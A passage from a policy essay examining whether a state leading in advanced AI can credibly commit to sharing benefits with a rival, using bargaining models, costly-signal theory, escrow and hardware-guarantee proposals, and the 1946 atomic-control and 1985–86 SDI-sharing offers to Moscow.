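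The cost of keeping up the standoff could also lead to war. Powell notes that a state able to deter an enemy may still prefer war if deterring it for ever costs more than trying to remove the threat. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the expense of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Governments that had to watch every large data centre in a rival country year after year might feel similar pressure.

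Deterrence could also make promises more believable. In Powell's model, the rival can count on getting as much as its own strength can extract. If the rival could disable the leader's data centres, the leader would have a reason beyond its pledge to keep sharing. The sceptics' remedy can therefore work alongside benefit-sharing for as long as the threat of sabotage remains effective.

### Uncertain and temporary leads

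In an article that Patell and Guest quote, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) state that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that they never consider whether a leader could deliberately build such trust. Patell and Guest accept that reassurance would be very hard if a rival were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. But modest reassurance may be enough to keep a rival that doubts either of these things from risking war.

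In the earlier example, fighting now was worth 0.40 to the rival. Suppose the leader might gain a decisive advantage and abuse it, leaving the rival with nothing. If that doesn't happen, the leader can credibly leave the rival as much as 0.60, because the leader could win only 0.40 by fighting. If the rival sees a 25% chance of the worst outcome, an offer of 0.60 is worth 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45, so the rival waits. An offer of 0.40 would be worth only 0.30, and the rival would attack. Once the chance of the worst outcome passes one in three, the rival would attack even if offered 0.60.

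In this example, the rival is compensated for living with the risk only in cases where the leader never gains a decisive advantage. This favours benefits that start now and continue while the two sides are roughly balanced over a share of a future windfall. Patell and Guest defend a strategy of restraint and say little about payments, but they suggest that shared gains, such as eradicating diseases, might partly offset a rival's fear of coercion.

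They also argue that a rival may expect the lead to be temporary, because it hopes to catch up in AI or to gain strength elsewhere. Reassurance would then have to last only until the balance changed. But by their own definition, the holder of a decisive advantage can keep its position indefinitely. A rival can therefore expect the lead to fade only if it thinks the advantage will fall short of decisive or the leader will choose not to entrench itself. A temporary lead would also give the leader, like Powell's declining state, a reason to act before its advantage disappeared. This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding about wars to preserve a monopoly on AGI.

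Doubt also creates risks. Powell shows that a state unsure of what its opponent will accept usually makes an offer that might be refused, because a more generous one would give away more if the opponent accepted. A leading state that believed its rival was only mildly worried might offer too little and learn of its mistake when the rival attacked.

There is some historical support for expecting patience. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that Washington seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They cite these cases to show how far fear of a rising rival can push people. But the United States did not attack in either case, although neither Moscow nor Beijing had promised to share benefits with it. These precedents are only partly reassuring,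 because neither country's first bombs enabled it to disarm the United States.

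## Whether a leading state can bind itself in advance

The sceptics describe a leading state that promises to share the benefits, grows stronger and is then free to break its promise. A government that foresees this can act while it still needs its rival's patience, by arranging to lose something valuable if it stops sharing, delivering some of the benefits early, or building limits into its own machines. Such a step should reassure a rival only if a leader with bad intentions would refuse to take it, or would have to behave well after taking it.

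### Four kinds of costly signal

In 1997 James Fearon described two kinds of costly signal. A state sinks costs when it spends something it cannot get back, and it ties its hands when it arranges to suffer if it later breaks its word. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noted that the two differ in when the state incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what it does later. Combining these differences gives four kinds of signal, so Quek added installment costs and reducible costs.

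| Signal | When the leader pays | Does the cost depend on keeping the promise? | A sharing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | It builds hospitals in the rival's country and gives them away |
| Installment cost | Later | No | It signs an inescapable contract to supply those hospitals for 20 years |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A president publicly pledges a tenth of AI tax revenue, at the risk of disgrace |
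| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | It leaves a deposit with a third party |

Some installment costs are unavoidable, such as the upkeep of something too expensive to dismantle. Others might go unpaid, and Quek notes that these need some other device to make them believable. A plain pledge to send a rival money every year is of the second kind, so it cannot prove good faith by itself.

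Quek tested all four signals on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible only when the costs were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. That is encouraging for deposits, but Quek's theory is mainly about convincing an opponent that one will fight, and the American public is a poor proxy for Chinese leaders. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a similar experiment on members of Israel's parliament in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*. Sunk costs and tied hands both influenced the members, but how much depended on their outlook on foreign policy, so a gift might impress one faction in Beijing but not another.

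### Why an ambitious leader would pay as well

Patell and Guest apply the four signals to a state that expects a decisive advantage and wants its rival to believe it will not abuse that advantage. The rival cannot tell whether the leader is restrained and has no wish to dominate, or is ambitious and waiting for the chance to.

Suppose either leader would lose 20 in a preventive war, and dominance would be worth 100 to the ambitious leader and nothing to the restrained one. To avoid the war, the restrained leader would give away up to 20. The ambitious leader would give away up to 120, because peace also preserves its chance to dominate. Any gift too large for the ambitious leader to make would therefore be far more than the restrained leader would give, so the rival can't learn from a gift which kind of leader gave it. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since both leaders would bear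 them whatever they did afterwards.

Tied hands and reducible costs work better because the penalty falls only on a leader that breaks its word. In the example, a penalty above 100 would make even the ambitious leader keep its pledge, so the rival would not need to know which kind of leader it faced. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a leader's reputation could be that severe. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gains by it, and other governments would have little leverage left. A deposit has the advantage of not depending on anyone's disapproval.

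In one case, a binding pledge would also reveal the leading state's intentions. An ambitious leader might be so afraid of being overtaken that it would rather fight now than hold a decisive advantage and not use it. If the penalty for breaking the pledge were large enough, that leader would refuse to sign, and the rival would take the refusal as a warning.

Securing a promise to share takes a smaller penalty than securing a promise not to dominate. If a leader would save 10 by ending its payments, a penalty of 11 is enough to keep it paying. But a leader about to gain 100 from dominance would accept the same penalty and stop paying as well. A penalty sized for the payments therefore protects them only if the leader has no plans to dominate.

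### When the government changes

A leading state's intentions can also change after it makes the promise. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem, because models of signalling usually assume that a state's "type", here its desire for dominance, stays fixed. Officials leave office, and those who stay may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

They give the condition under which a rival will still hold back:

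p ≤ c / V

A rival deciding whether to start a preventive war can weigh what it would lose in the war against what it would lose if the leader subordinated it, multiplied by the chance that a restrained government becomes aggressive before the decisive advantage arrives. If the rival would lose 20 in a war and 100 if subordinated, it tolerates up to a 20% chance. Suppose each American presidential election has a 10% chance of producing a government that would abuse the advantage. The chance that at least one does so is 19% over two elections and 27% over three, so the rival can wait if it expects the advantage after the second election, but not if it expects it after the third. Slow progress in AI makes most promises easier to believe, but it also allows more elections in which such a government could take power.

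A new government with no hostile intent may still end a sharing agreement because it prefers to spend the money at home. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran within three years, after a change of president. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that any lasting halt to dangerous AI work would have to be sturdier than that deal to survive changes in domestic politics.

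Patell and Guest suggest appointing military and political leaders with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and keeping up regular diplomacy so that the rival's evidence about American intentions stays current. Neither measure gives the rival much evidence about later leaders. A large enough penalty for breaking the promise would reassure the rival more, because later leaders would face it too. The condition above matters when the penalty is too small to restrain an aggressive government.

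### Assets in escrow

In an escrow arrangement, an independent third party holds something the leader owns and returns it only if the leader keeps its promise. *Sharing the AI Windfall* adds that a forfeited deposit could go to the competitor as some compensation for the broken promise.

The leader and its rival would first have to agree when the deposit is returned. If the leader gets it back on a fixed date, or when AI reaches some level of capability, an ambitious leader could wait for the refund and then break its promise. Patell and Guest propose delaying the refund until several years after AI reaches a given level of capability. That would give the rival a period of relative safety in which to negotiate a new international order or catch up. Alternatively, the leader could deposit something it can still use while the third party holds it. Computing power suits this well, because the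 leader could place many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy them.

The deposit also has to be large enough to make breaking the promise unprofitable. Suppose the leader has promised other countries 15% of its income from advanced AI, and that this income comes to $200 trillion over ten years. Breaking the promise at the start would save it $30 trillion. If a third party held $2 trillion of the leader's money, a vast sum by today's standards, a leader that cared only about money would forfeit the deposit and come out $28 trillion ahead. If AI income turned out to be twice as high, breaking the promise would save $60 trillion, and the deposit would still be $2 trillion.

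If the leader instead keeps a fifth of its computing power abroad, rather than cash, and its income is proportional to its computing power, losing that fifth would cost it $40 trillion over the ten years. That is more than the $30 trillion it would save by breaking its promise. If AI income doubled, both figures would double. On these assumptions, the leader has a financial reason to keep its promise whenever the share of its computing power abroad exceeds the share of income it promised, however rich it becomes.

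The assumptions are generous, though. If the leader could replace the lost machines in two years, it would lose a fifth of its income for those two years, or $8 trillion, which would not be enough to stop it from breaking the promise. To keep the promise credible, three-quarters of its computing power would have to be abroad. The leader would also do its least valuable work on the machines it might lose, which would make the loss smaller. It would have to keep sending chips abroad as its total grew, so the rival would need a reliable count of the chips at home.

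| What the leader forfeits | Loss | Saving from breaking the promise | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion in cash | $2 trillion | $30 trillion | No |
| A fifth of its computing power, irreplaceable | $40 trillion | $30 trillion | Yes |
| A fifth of its computing power, replaced in two years | $8 trillion | $30 trillion | No |

A cash deposit could also grow with the leader's economy. Patell and Guest also mention depositing things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. But a government seems very unlikely to give up $30 trillion to recover an artifact, even the Declaration of Independence.

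A leader with overwhelming military power might also take its deposit back by force. Patell and Guest's partial answer is that the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it saw the leader attack another country, so the leader would have to strike the rival and the holder at the same moment to recover them. This works better for chips than for money, because a government can reissue its own currency but can't restore destroyed chips. Even so, a small neutral country might hesitate to destroy the property of a state that had just defeated a great power. The leader would also risk the holder seizing the chips on a false pretext. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such terms today, and far from obvious that it should.

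### Sharing now or promising to share later

If a leading state has already delivered benefits, its rival does not have to trust it to do so. According to *Sharing the AI Windfall*, benefits require the least trust when the recipient can easily verify that it has received them and the giver cannot easily take them back. Cash meets both conditions, whereas protection under another country's nuclear umbrella is hard to verify.

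Early delivery has a drawback because the rival may keep the gift even if it acts. In the first section's invented example, acting was worth 70 to the rival, falling behind was worth 60, the promised share added 30 and the chance of subordination was 0.1. If the rival thinks the chance of delivery is only a half, waiting is worth 0.9 × (60 + 15) = 67.5, so it acts. If the leader hands over half the share at once and promises the rest, waiting is worth 0.9 × (60 + 15 + 7.5) = 74.25, which is more than 70. But if the gift would survive a conflict, acting is now worth 85, and the leader has increased the rival's incentive to act. Gifts that would lose their value in a war, such as factories that depend on the leader's spare parts or medicines that need regular supply, are therefore more useful.

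In a staged exchange, the leader does not pay for restraint that has not yet happened. Suppose it pays the $30 trillion in ten yearly payments of $3 trillion, and the rival's restraint is worth $4 trillion a year to the leader. The leader then gains each year by continuing, and whichever side goes first risks only one year's payment or restraint. But a leader with a decisive advantage no longer needs the rival's restraint. If it gained that advantage after six years, the payments would stop at $18 trillion. The rival should therefore value the offer by what it would receive before then. The leader could make the early payments larger, but it would have to raise the money before AI had made it rich.

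Ratifying a treaty reassures a rival more as a costly signal than as a commitment, two uses of international institutions that Martin (2010) distinguishes in *International Institutions*. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, which normally requires support from both parties. Ratification therefore gives a rival evidence about the people likely to form the next government, which a president's word cannot. But a later government can still leave the treaty. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

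Penalties agreed in advance are more useful if they take effect automatically. Patell and Guest point to the "snapback" in the Iran deal. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A sharing treaty could work the same way. If the leader missed a payment, its deposit would go to the rival unless a panel stopped the transfer. The rival would not have to win a vote against the leader. But the rival could make false complaints, so someone would need the power to halt the penalty, and a dominant leader could put pressure on whoever held that power.

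### Guarantees built into chips

A model that runs on the rival's own machines could be delivered early and stay useful. Special hardware might offer a middle course between remote access, which the leader can end, and a copy of the weights, which it cannot recall. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a mechanism called a flexHEG to AI chips. A separate processor monitors the AI chip and can block work that would break an agreed rule, while a secure enclosure protects the hardware from tampering. The device can also report that a state has complied without revealing its code or data.

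Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe three uses that bear on sharing:

- Locked copies: the leader installs its model on the rival's chips, which keep the weights from leaving and the safeguards in place. The leader cannot withdraw the model, and the rival can use it in private.
- A sharing rule: the leader's chips refuse to deploy a new model until certain other states have received it. Aarne and Petrie think this would be hard to build without a trusted third party, and expect that governments would more probably enforce sharing by other means, perhaps in return for a market price.
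- Mutual licences: each group of states gets a switch like those in Bostrom's scheme, able to disable much of the others' computing power. A lagging state could use the threat to make the leader slow down or share.

Locked copies are the most promising of these for reassurance, because they give a rival lasting use of a system without giving it the means to build the next one. But they would not oblige the leader to share later models, and a year-old copy might soon be worth little.

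A rival would have to trust the hardware, and it has reason to be suspicious. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. They suggest that states design the device together and justify each choice to one another. If that failed, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever their results differed. This might raise the cost of the security measures from perhaps 5% of the chip's cost to 10%.

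Inspectors would also have to watch production. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in every thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the tests would catch at least one 63% of the time, and with 5,000, more than 99% of the time. This would protect well against a secret training project, which needs many chips, but poorly against the theft of a locked model, because a thief may need only one faulty device. A leader worried about such theft would probably share older models.

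Patell and Guest cite the designers' estimate that this technology might still need "several years" of development. Enclosures that could resist a determined state are probably the hardest part, because physical security is a less developed science than cryptography. Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours halting frontier AI, are more pessimistic. In a list of research questions, they class benefit-sharing as a "soft" commitment and say hard ones are "likely technically infeasible". They leave open what anyone could do if a state in sole control of AI broke its agreement.

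### What a rival could check

Some promises can be checked without special technology. A government can tell whether a payment has arrived or whether a model answers its questions. It is much harder to check that the payment is the agreed share of the leader's true profits, or that the leader isn't holding back a better model.

Chips with guarantees would help with part of this problem. If every large job in a data centre ran on them, outsiders could confirm that nobody had secretly trained a model there and could match each model on the market to a declared training run. But this would not reveal a model trained on ordinary chips elsewhere and never released. Aarne and Petrie suggest that companies are unlikely to spend enormous sums on models they cannot sell, which is reasonable but does not apply to armed forces. To rule out a secret military model, states would have to track nearly all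 powerful chips from the factory onwards and rely on their spies to find the rest.

### Protecting the rival as well as the payments

A device that guarantees payment may do nothing to stop an attack. Patell and Guest concentrate on devices that make an attack harder, such as "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. The rival would need proof that the restriction was real, that these weapons made up most of the leader's arsenal, and that the leader could not make the weapons falsely detect an attack. A simpler version would be a missile that disables itself when it crosses a certain border, because it would only need to detect its own location.

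Developers could also train the leading state's AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But such training is unreliable, and anyone who holds the weights can easily undo it. A system that refused to plan an attack might still help build a successor that would not refuse. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, though the law would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack run by AI might fall outside that definition because it could use no soldiers and end within a day.

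| Device | Does it secure the benefits? | Does it make subordination less likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Early gifts | Yes, those already delivered | No, unless they strengthen the rival |
| Cash in escrow | Only if it exceeds what the leader would save | Hardly |
| Computing power abroad | Yes, if the share is large and hard to replace | Somewhat, while the leader still needs the machines |
| Ratified treaty | Partly | Little |
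| Locked copies on the rival's chips | Yes, for the models already installed | Yes, by narrowing the gap |
| Mutual licences | Indirectly, by giving the rival leverage | Yes, if they cover the leader's best machines |
| Active shields | No | Yes, if the rival can verify them |

Of the devices that do both jobs, only computing power abroad needs no new invention, and it asks the most of the leader's politicians.

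Combining commitment devices can work even when each would fail alone. In the first section's table, a rival sees a 0.3 chance of subordination and doubts that the leading state will deliver the promised benefits. The rival still acts if delivery becomes certain or if the chance of subordination falls to 0.2, but it waits if both happen.

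## Two American offers to the Soviet Union, 1946 and 1985–86

The United States has twice offered to share a feared military technology with its main rival. In 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed putting atomic energy under an international agency. In 1985 and 1986, President Ronald Reagan offered to share a planned defence against nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union turned down both offers. Both went further than benefit-sharing because they would have changed the balance of power between the two countries.

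### The plan for an atomic agency

In January 1946 the American Secretary of State asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how to control atomic energy. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, did most of the work. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) started from the view that no country could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons. Scientists everywhere knew the basic physics, and other countries had an overwhelming incentive to build bombs. The United States might then be worse off than its enemies, because its reluctance to start wars left it more exposed to surprise attack. Like any leader that expects to lose its lead, the United States therefore had good reason to trade it while it could.

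Acheson's committee saw little hope in a treaty that merely outlawed atomic weapons and sent inspectors to police national programmes. Its consultants' plan, which became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, called for an international Atomic Development Authority to do the dangerous work itself. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and run the plants that could make bomb material, leaving safer research to individual countries. Anyone else who mined uranium would be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to prove what the uranium was for. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no government could gain much by seizing those on its own soil. Forethought's AI project, by contrast, would leave half of the computing power in the United States.

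The Americans would give up their secrets in four stages:

1. During the negotiations, other governments would learn enough to judge whether the plan could work.
2. When the Authority was set up, it would receive most of the remaining science.
3. When it was ready to run plants, it would receive the industrial know-how.
4. Last of all, it would learn how to build a bomb.

The committee estimated that the first stage might save a well-equipped country up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. The plan let the United States keep making bombs after the Authority opened and decide when to stop based on its own security.

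President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch added that no state should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the agreement. He also said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working. Acheson's committee had already left the date to Washington, and Baruch turned that open question into a firm condition, which people often treat as his own.

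Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing bombs within three months. Each government would then pass laws to punish its own offenders, and the veto would remain. This resembled the kind of treaty that Acheson's committee had dismissed. It would have removed the American bombs while leaving the Soviet programme almost unwatched. In 1947 Moscow accepted periodic inspection of declared plants, but that would not have uncovered secret ones.

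On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, which never came. The talks deadlocked in 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Why Moscow refused in 1946

Some historians blame the terms. Acheson later wrote that Baruch's language on punishment was almost certain to wreck any chance of Soviet acceptance. The United States and its friends had a majority in the United Nations, so without a veto the Soviet Union could have faced penalties approved by its opponents. It would also have had to open its territory and give up its programme while the Americans still had bombs. If the terms were the main obstacle, a more generous plan might have succeeded.

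Another explanation is that Stalin could not tolerate inspection on any terms. The Authority would have surveyed Soviet territory, owned Soviet mines and sent foreigners to work in them. Stalin's government hid from foreigners both its military weaknesses and the prison camps that supplied labour to its atomic programme. Restoring the veto would not have met this objection, and delaying the inspections would have helped little because the Authority could not work without them.

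Other historians think Stalin had already made up his mind. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, he set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb under Lavrenty Beria, the head of the NKVD, which ran the police and prison camps. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), argues that Stalin wanted his own bomb whatever Washington proposed. Stalin's spies had also obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, so the secret the United States planned to share last was of little use to him. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote.

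Stalin's decision is the best documented of these causes, and it makes the other two hard to test, because a government that meant to build a bomb had reason to find fault with any plan. But American conduct did nothing to change his mind. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific in the weeks after Baruch's speech. On 1 August Truman signed a law that stopped Americans from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, their wartime partner. The historian Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither government was prepared to take the risks that the other's terms required. An earlier offer might have had a better chance, because by 1946 accepting would have required Stalin to cancel a programme he already fully supported.

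### Why a shield looked like preparation for an attack

In March 1983 Reagan announced research into a defence against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Weapons on the ground and in space would destroy enemy missiles in flight. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty had kept such defences very small, so each superpower knew that the other could retaliate against an attack, and neither had much to gain from striking first.

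An imperfect shield would be much more useful to a country that attacked first than to one that waited. As an invented example, suppose the leader's shield stops 90% of incoming warheads, and its surprise attack would destroy 90% of the rival's warheads on the ground.

| Rival's warheads | Warheads that reach the leader if the rival attacks first | Warheads that reach the leader if the rival is retaliating |
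|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

The shield would not save the leader from a full attack by 10,000 warheads. But if the leader struck first, only 1,000 of the rival's warheads would survive, and the shield would stop 900 of them. Cutting both arsenals makes the rival's position worse at first, because it can retaliate with fewer warheads. The danger disappears only when no warheads are left. This explains why Moscow refused to separate missile cuts from limits on SDI.

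Sharing the shield could have removed much of the danger. If the rival also had a shield, only 1,000 of 10,000 attacking warheads would reach it. If those 1,000 did a tenth of the damage that all 10,000 would have done, the rival would keep 9,100 of its own warheads, and 910 of them would get through the attacker's shield in retaliation. Reagan's offer therefore addressed the fear of subordination directly, which money or medicine could not do. But the rival would have been safe only if the United States had delivered the shield.

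### Geneva, November 1985

Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, first met at Geneva. On the first afternoon, according to the State Department's *Geneva (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 2nd Session* (1985), Gorbachev said that attackers could get through any shield, so SDI made sense only as protection against a retaliatory strike. Reagan replied that if the technology worked, both countries should have it, and neither should deploy it before the other. As evidence of American good faith, he read out a list of past American proposals on nuclear weapons, starting from 14 June 1946, the day of Baruch's speech.

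When the two leaders left for a walk, their advisers continued the argument. A Soviet official asked how anyone could know that an American government would keep the promise 10 or 15 years later. One American note attributes the question to Georgy Korniyenko, the deputy foreign minister, and the other to his superior, Eduard Shevardnadze. Secretary of State George Shultz replied that Soviet scientists could visit American laboratories, that sharing was in America's own interest because a one-sided defence would alarm the other side and make both less safe, and that a shield would become an insurance policy as the number of missiles fell towards zero.

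Shultz's second answer was the strongest, since a promise is easier to believe when keeping it serves whoever made it. But it would persuade only someone who already accepted that the United States did not want superiority, and Moscow doubted that. An American government that did want superiority would have had good reason to make the same promise and then keep the shield to itself.

Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, admitted that no administration could bind later ones, but offered as reassurance that the United States had kept observing arms agreements after they expired. That reassurance weakened in 1986, when Reagan abandoned the limits in SALT II, an unratified treaty on long-range weapons, and blamed Soviet violations. Soviet officials also had good reason to worry about later presidents. In a televised debate in 1984, Reagan's election opponent, Walter Mondale,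 had sharply opposed sharing such advanced technology with the Soviet Union.

Gorbachev returned to the subject the next morning. According to the American record, *Geneva (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 5th Session* (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, 1985), he said that the United States might be seeking the ability to strike first and that Moscow had to plan for the worst. He feared that weapons in space could also hit targets on the ground. He doubted the offer to share because the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies. He agreed to open laboratories only after a ban on space weapons, because he was willing to verify a ban but not a programme to build such weapons.

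Gorbachev then asked why Reagan would not believe him when he said the Soviet Union would never attack. Reagan answered that no one could ask the American people to rely on his personal faith instead of a sound defence. Yet Reagan was asking Gorbachev to accept a similar assurance, a promise that would have to be kept after Reagan left office.

### Reykjavik, October 1986

The leaders met again at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. On the first afternoon Reagan offered a treaty that would commit the United States to share the benefits of missile defence once both sides had eliminated their ballistic missiles. He later described it as "a binding treaty" (Reagan, 1986, *Remarks and a Question-and-Answer Session With Broadcast Journalists*). Whichever country reached the testing stage would invite the other to watch the tests and, if the system worked, would share it.

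At the end of that session Gorbachev said he could not take the idea seriously. The American note, published by the National Security Archive as *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), records his complaint that Washington would not give the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories". He added that sharing high technology would be "a second American Revolution" and would not happen. The wording is a note-taker's paraphrase, and National Security Archive (2006), a Washington research institute's collection of summit documents, has "milking machines" instead. Reagan replied that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not receive the benefits.

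Gorbachev was judging a promise about the distant future by Washington's behaviour at the time. Dairy equipment has little military value, so a government that withheld it seemed unlikely to hand over an advanced missile shield. Beijing could raise the same objection to Amodei's proposal to withhold chips but share AI's benefits. Selling the equipment would have removed Gorbachev's objection, but it would not have proved that Washington would share the shield, because a government that meant to keep the shield could also have sold the equipment.

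The offer was also vague. Reagan spoke at different times of sharing research, findings, benefits and the finished system. He did not settle who would pay or whether Soviet engineers would receive the designs, which would also have shown them how to defeat the shield. Moscow's press noticed signs of doubt in Washington. The government newspaper *Izvestiya* ran an article on 20 October 1986 headlined "Reagan 'Corrected' by Poindexter on SDI Sharing", according to a collection of translations held by DTIC, a Pentagon technical library. John Poindexter had succeeded McFarlane as national security adviser. The headline is better evidence of how Moscow presented the offer to Soviet readers than of what Poindexter thought.

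### Limits on testing instead of a share

Gorbachev came to Reykjavik with a different way to deal with SDI. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he proposed halving long-range nuclear weapons and removing American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Both countries would also keep to the ABM Treaty for ten years and, during that time, confine any space-based parts of a missile defence to the laboratory.

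In the last session, the two leaders nearly agreed to eliminate all their nuclear weapons by the end of 1996. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), a translation of the Soviet record, shows that the talks failed over the word "laboratory". Reagan would accept only the limits he believed the ABM Treaty already imposed, which in his view allowed some tests outside the laboratory. Gorbachev said he would sign within two minutes if Reagan agreed to keep tests out of space. Neither man mentioned sharing the shield in this exchange.

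Limits on testing required less trust than a promise to share. They would take effect at once, so Gorbachev would not have to rely on whoever was president in 1996. A test in space would be hard to hide, and without tests the United States could not build a shield it trusted. But the limits would last only ten years, after which the Americans could deploy a shield, and laboratory work could continue in the meantime. The proposal was a bargain over the sources of power, as in Chadefaux's model, and both sides could bargain again.

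It is less clear how much Gorbachev feared a first strike. He had raised the possibility at Geneva, but at Reykjavik he told Reagan that SDI was not a military concern and that the Soviet Union would find its own response. His scientists had told him that decoys and extra warheads could defeat a shield cheaply. At his press conference after the summit, he said the main danger was political, because SDI would create suspicion (Los Angeles Times, 1986). He had reason to sound alarmed when he wanted concessions and confident when he wanted to look strong.

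His private remarks are more useful. The National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986) contains notes from a meeting of the Soviet leadership two days after the summit. Gorbachev said that the Americans hoped to win military superiority through SDI and to exhaust the Soviet economy in an arms race. He said Moscow should have received "complete guarantees of our security" after offering to give up all nuclear weapons. The only mention of a first strike came from KGB head Viktor Chebrikov, who seems to have been passing on Chinese comments. Gorbachev was defending his conduct of a failed summit, so these notes are not neutral either, but they suggest that the leadership worried more about losing equality with the United States than about a sudden attack.

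The National Security Archive collection asks what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted Reagan's offer to share. Washington would have come under pressure to deliver, against strong resistance from its own military and foreign-policy officials. But the offer assumed that SDI would go ahead, so Gorbachev would have had to drop his demand for limits on testing in return for a promise that many American officials would have tried to block. By 30 October the Politburo was willing to allow tests in the air and at sites on the ground, though still not in space. It was too late for a deal, because a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran was about to engulf Reagan's government.

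In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped tying an agreement on intermediate-range missiles to SDI. He and Reagan signed the treaty at their Washington summit that December, although the United States had shared no missile-defence technology. A week before the summit, Gorbachev said that SDI would not be a subject of the negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Researching Space Defenses, Gorbachev Says*. The treaty eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let each side inspect the other's sites. The Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles and the United States more than 800.

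The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Reagan and Gorbachev* (2018) credits the talks at Reykjavik with preparing the way for the treaty. Moscow also had direct reasons to sign, since the treaty removed American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. SDI had also come to look less dangerous. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently freed from internal exile, argued publicly that the Soviet Union could overcome a shield cheaply and should stop holding up other agreements. In late 1987 Congress restricted SDI tests to those allowed under the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, which gave Moscow part of what Reagan had refused. In Patell and Guest's terms, the chance that the United States could gain a decisive advantage had fallen, so its intentions mattered less.

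### How far the two cases can guide policy on AI

| | 1946 | 1985–86 |
|---|---|---|
| What the United States had | Working bombs | A research programme |
| What it offered | International ownership of atomic materials and plants | A share in a future missile defence |
| What it wanted first | Working controls on Soviet territory | Freedom to test, and an end to ballistic missiles |
| What Moscow asked for instead | A ban, and destruction of American bombs | Ten years of laboratory work only |
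| Result | Deadlock, then a Soviet bomb | No deal, then a treaty on other missiles |

Both times Moscow asked for limits on American weapons instead of a better share, which fits the sceptics' view that control matters more than access. But a rival can be expected to ask the leader to disarm even if it isn't afraid, because it gains from any loss to the leader, so the 1946 proposals are weak evidence of Soviet fears. The private notes of 1986 are stronger evidence, because Gorbachev had less reason to exaggerate to colleagues who already shared his suspicions.

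The cases are also a poor test of whether sharing profits or civilian technology would reassure a rival. In 1946 Washington offered international control of atomic energy on terms that Moscow disliked, and in 1985–86 it offered to share a missile defence that it could not yet build. Neither offer included money or medicine in exchange for tolerating American superiority. Gorbachev's doubts about delivery would apply to any distant promise, but we cannot infer from his refusal how he would have responded to benefits that had already arrived.

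The United States also made both offers to the same rival, at times of deep hostility. Two governments with more trade or a longer record of kept agreements might have behaved differently. Because the United States never carried out either plan, nobody learned whether it would have kept its word or whether Moscow would have felt safer if it had. The nuclear help that Washington did provide after Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace speech went mostly to countries that were not competing with it for military supremacy.

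## When states relied on shared nuclear fuel, satellites and navigation

Unlike the two offers to the Soviet Union, three sharing arrangements went ahead. From the 1950s, the United States and its partners gave other countries reactors and nuclear fuel, a share in a global satellite network, and free satellite navigation. Some of the AI proposals described earlier borrow directly from the nuclear and satellite network arrangements. If access were enough, the recipients should have lost interest in owning the technology themselves.

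### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

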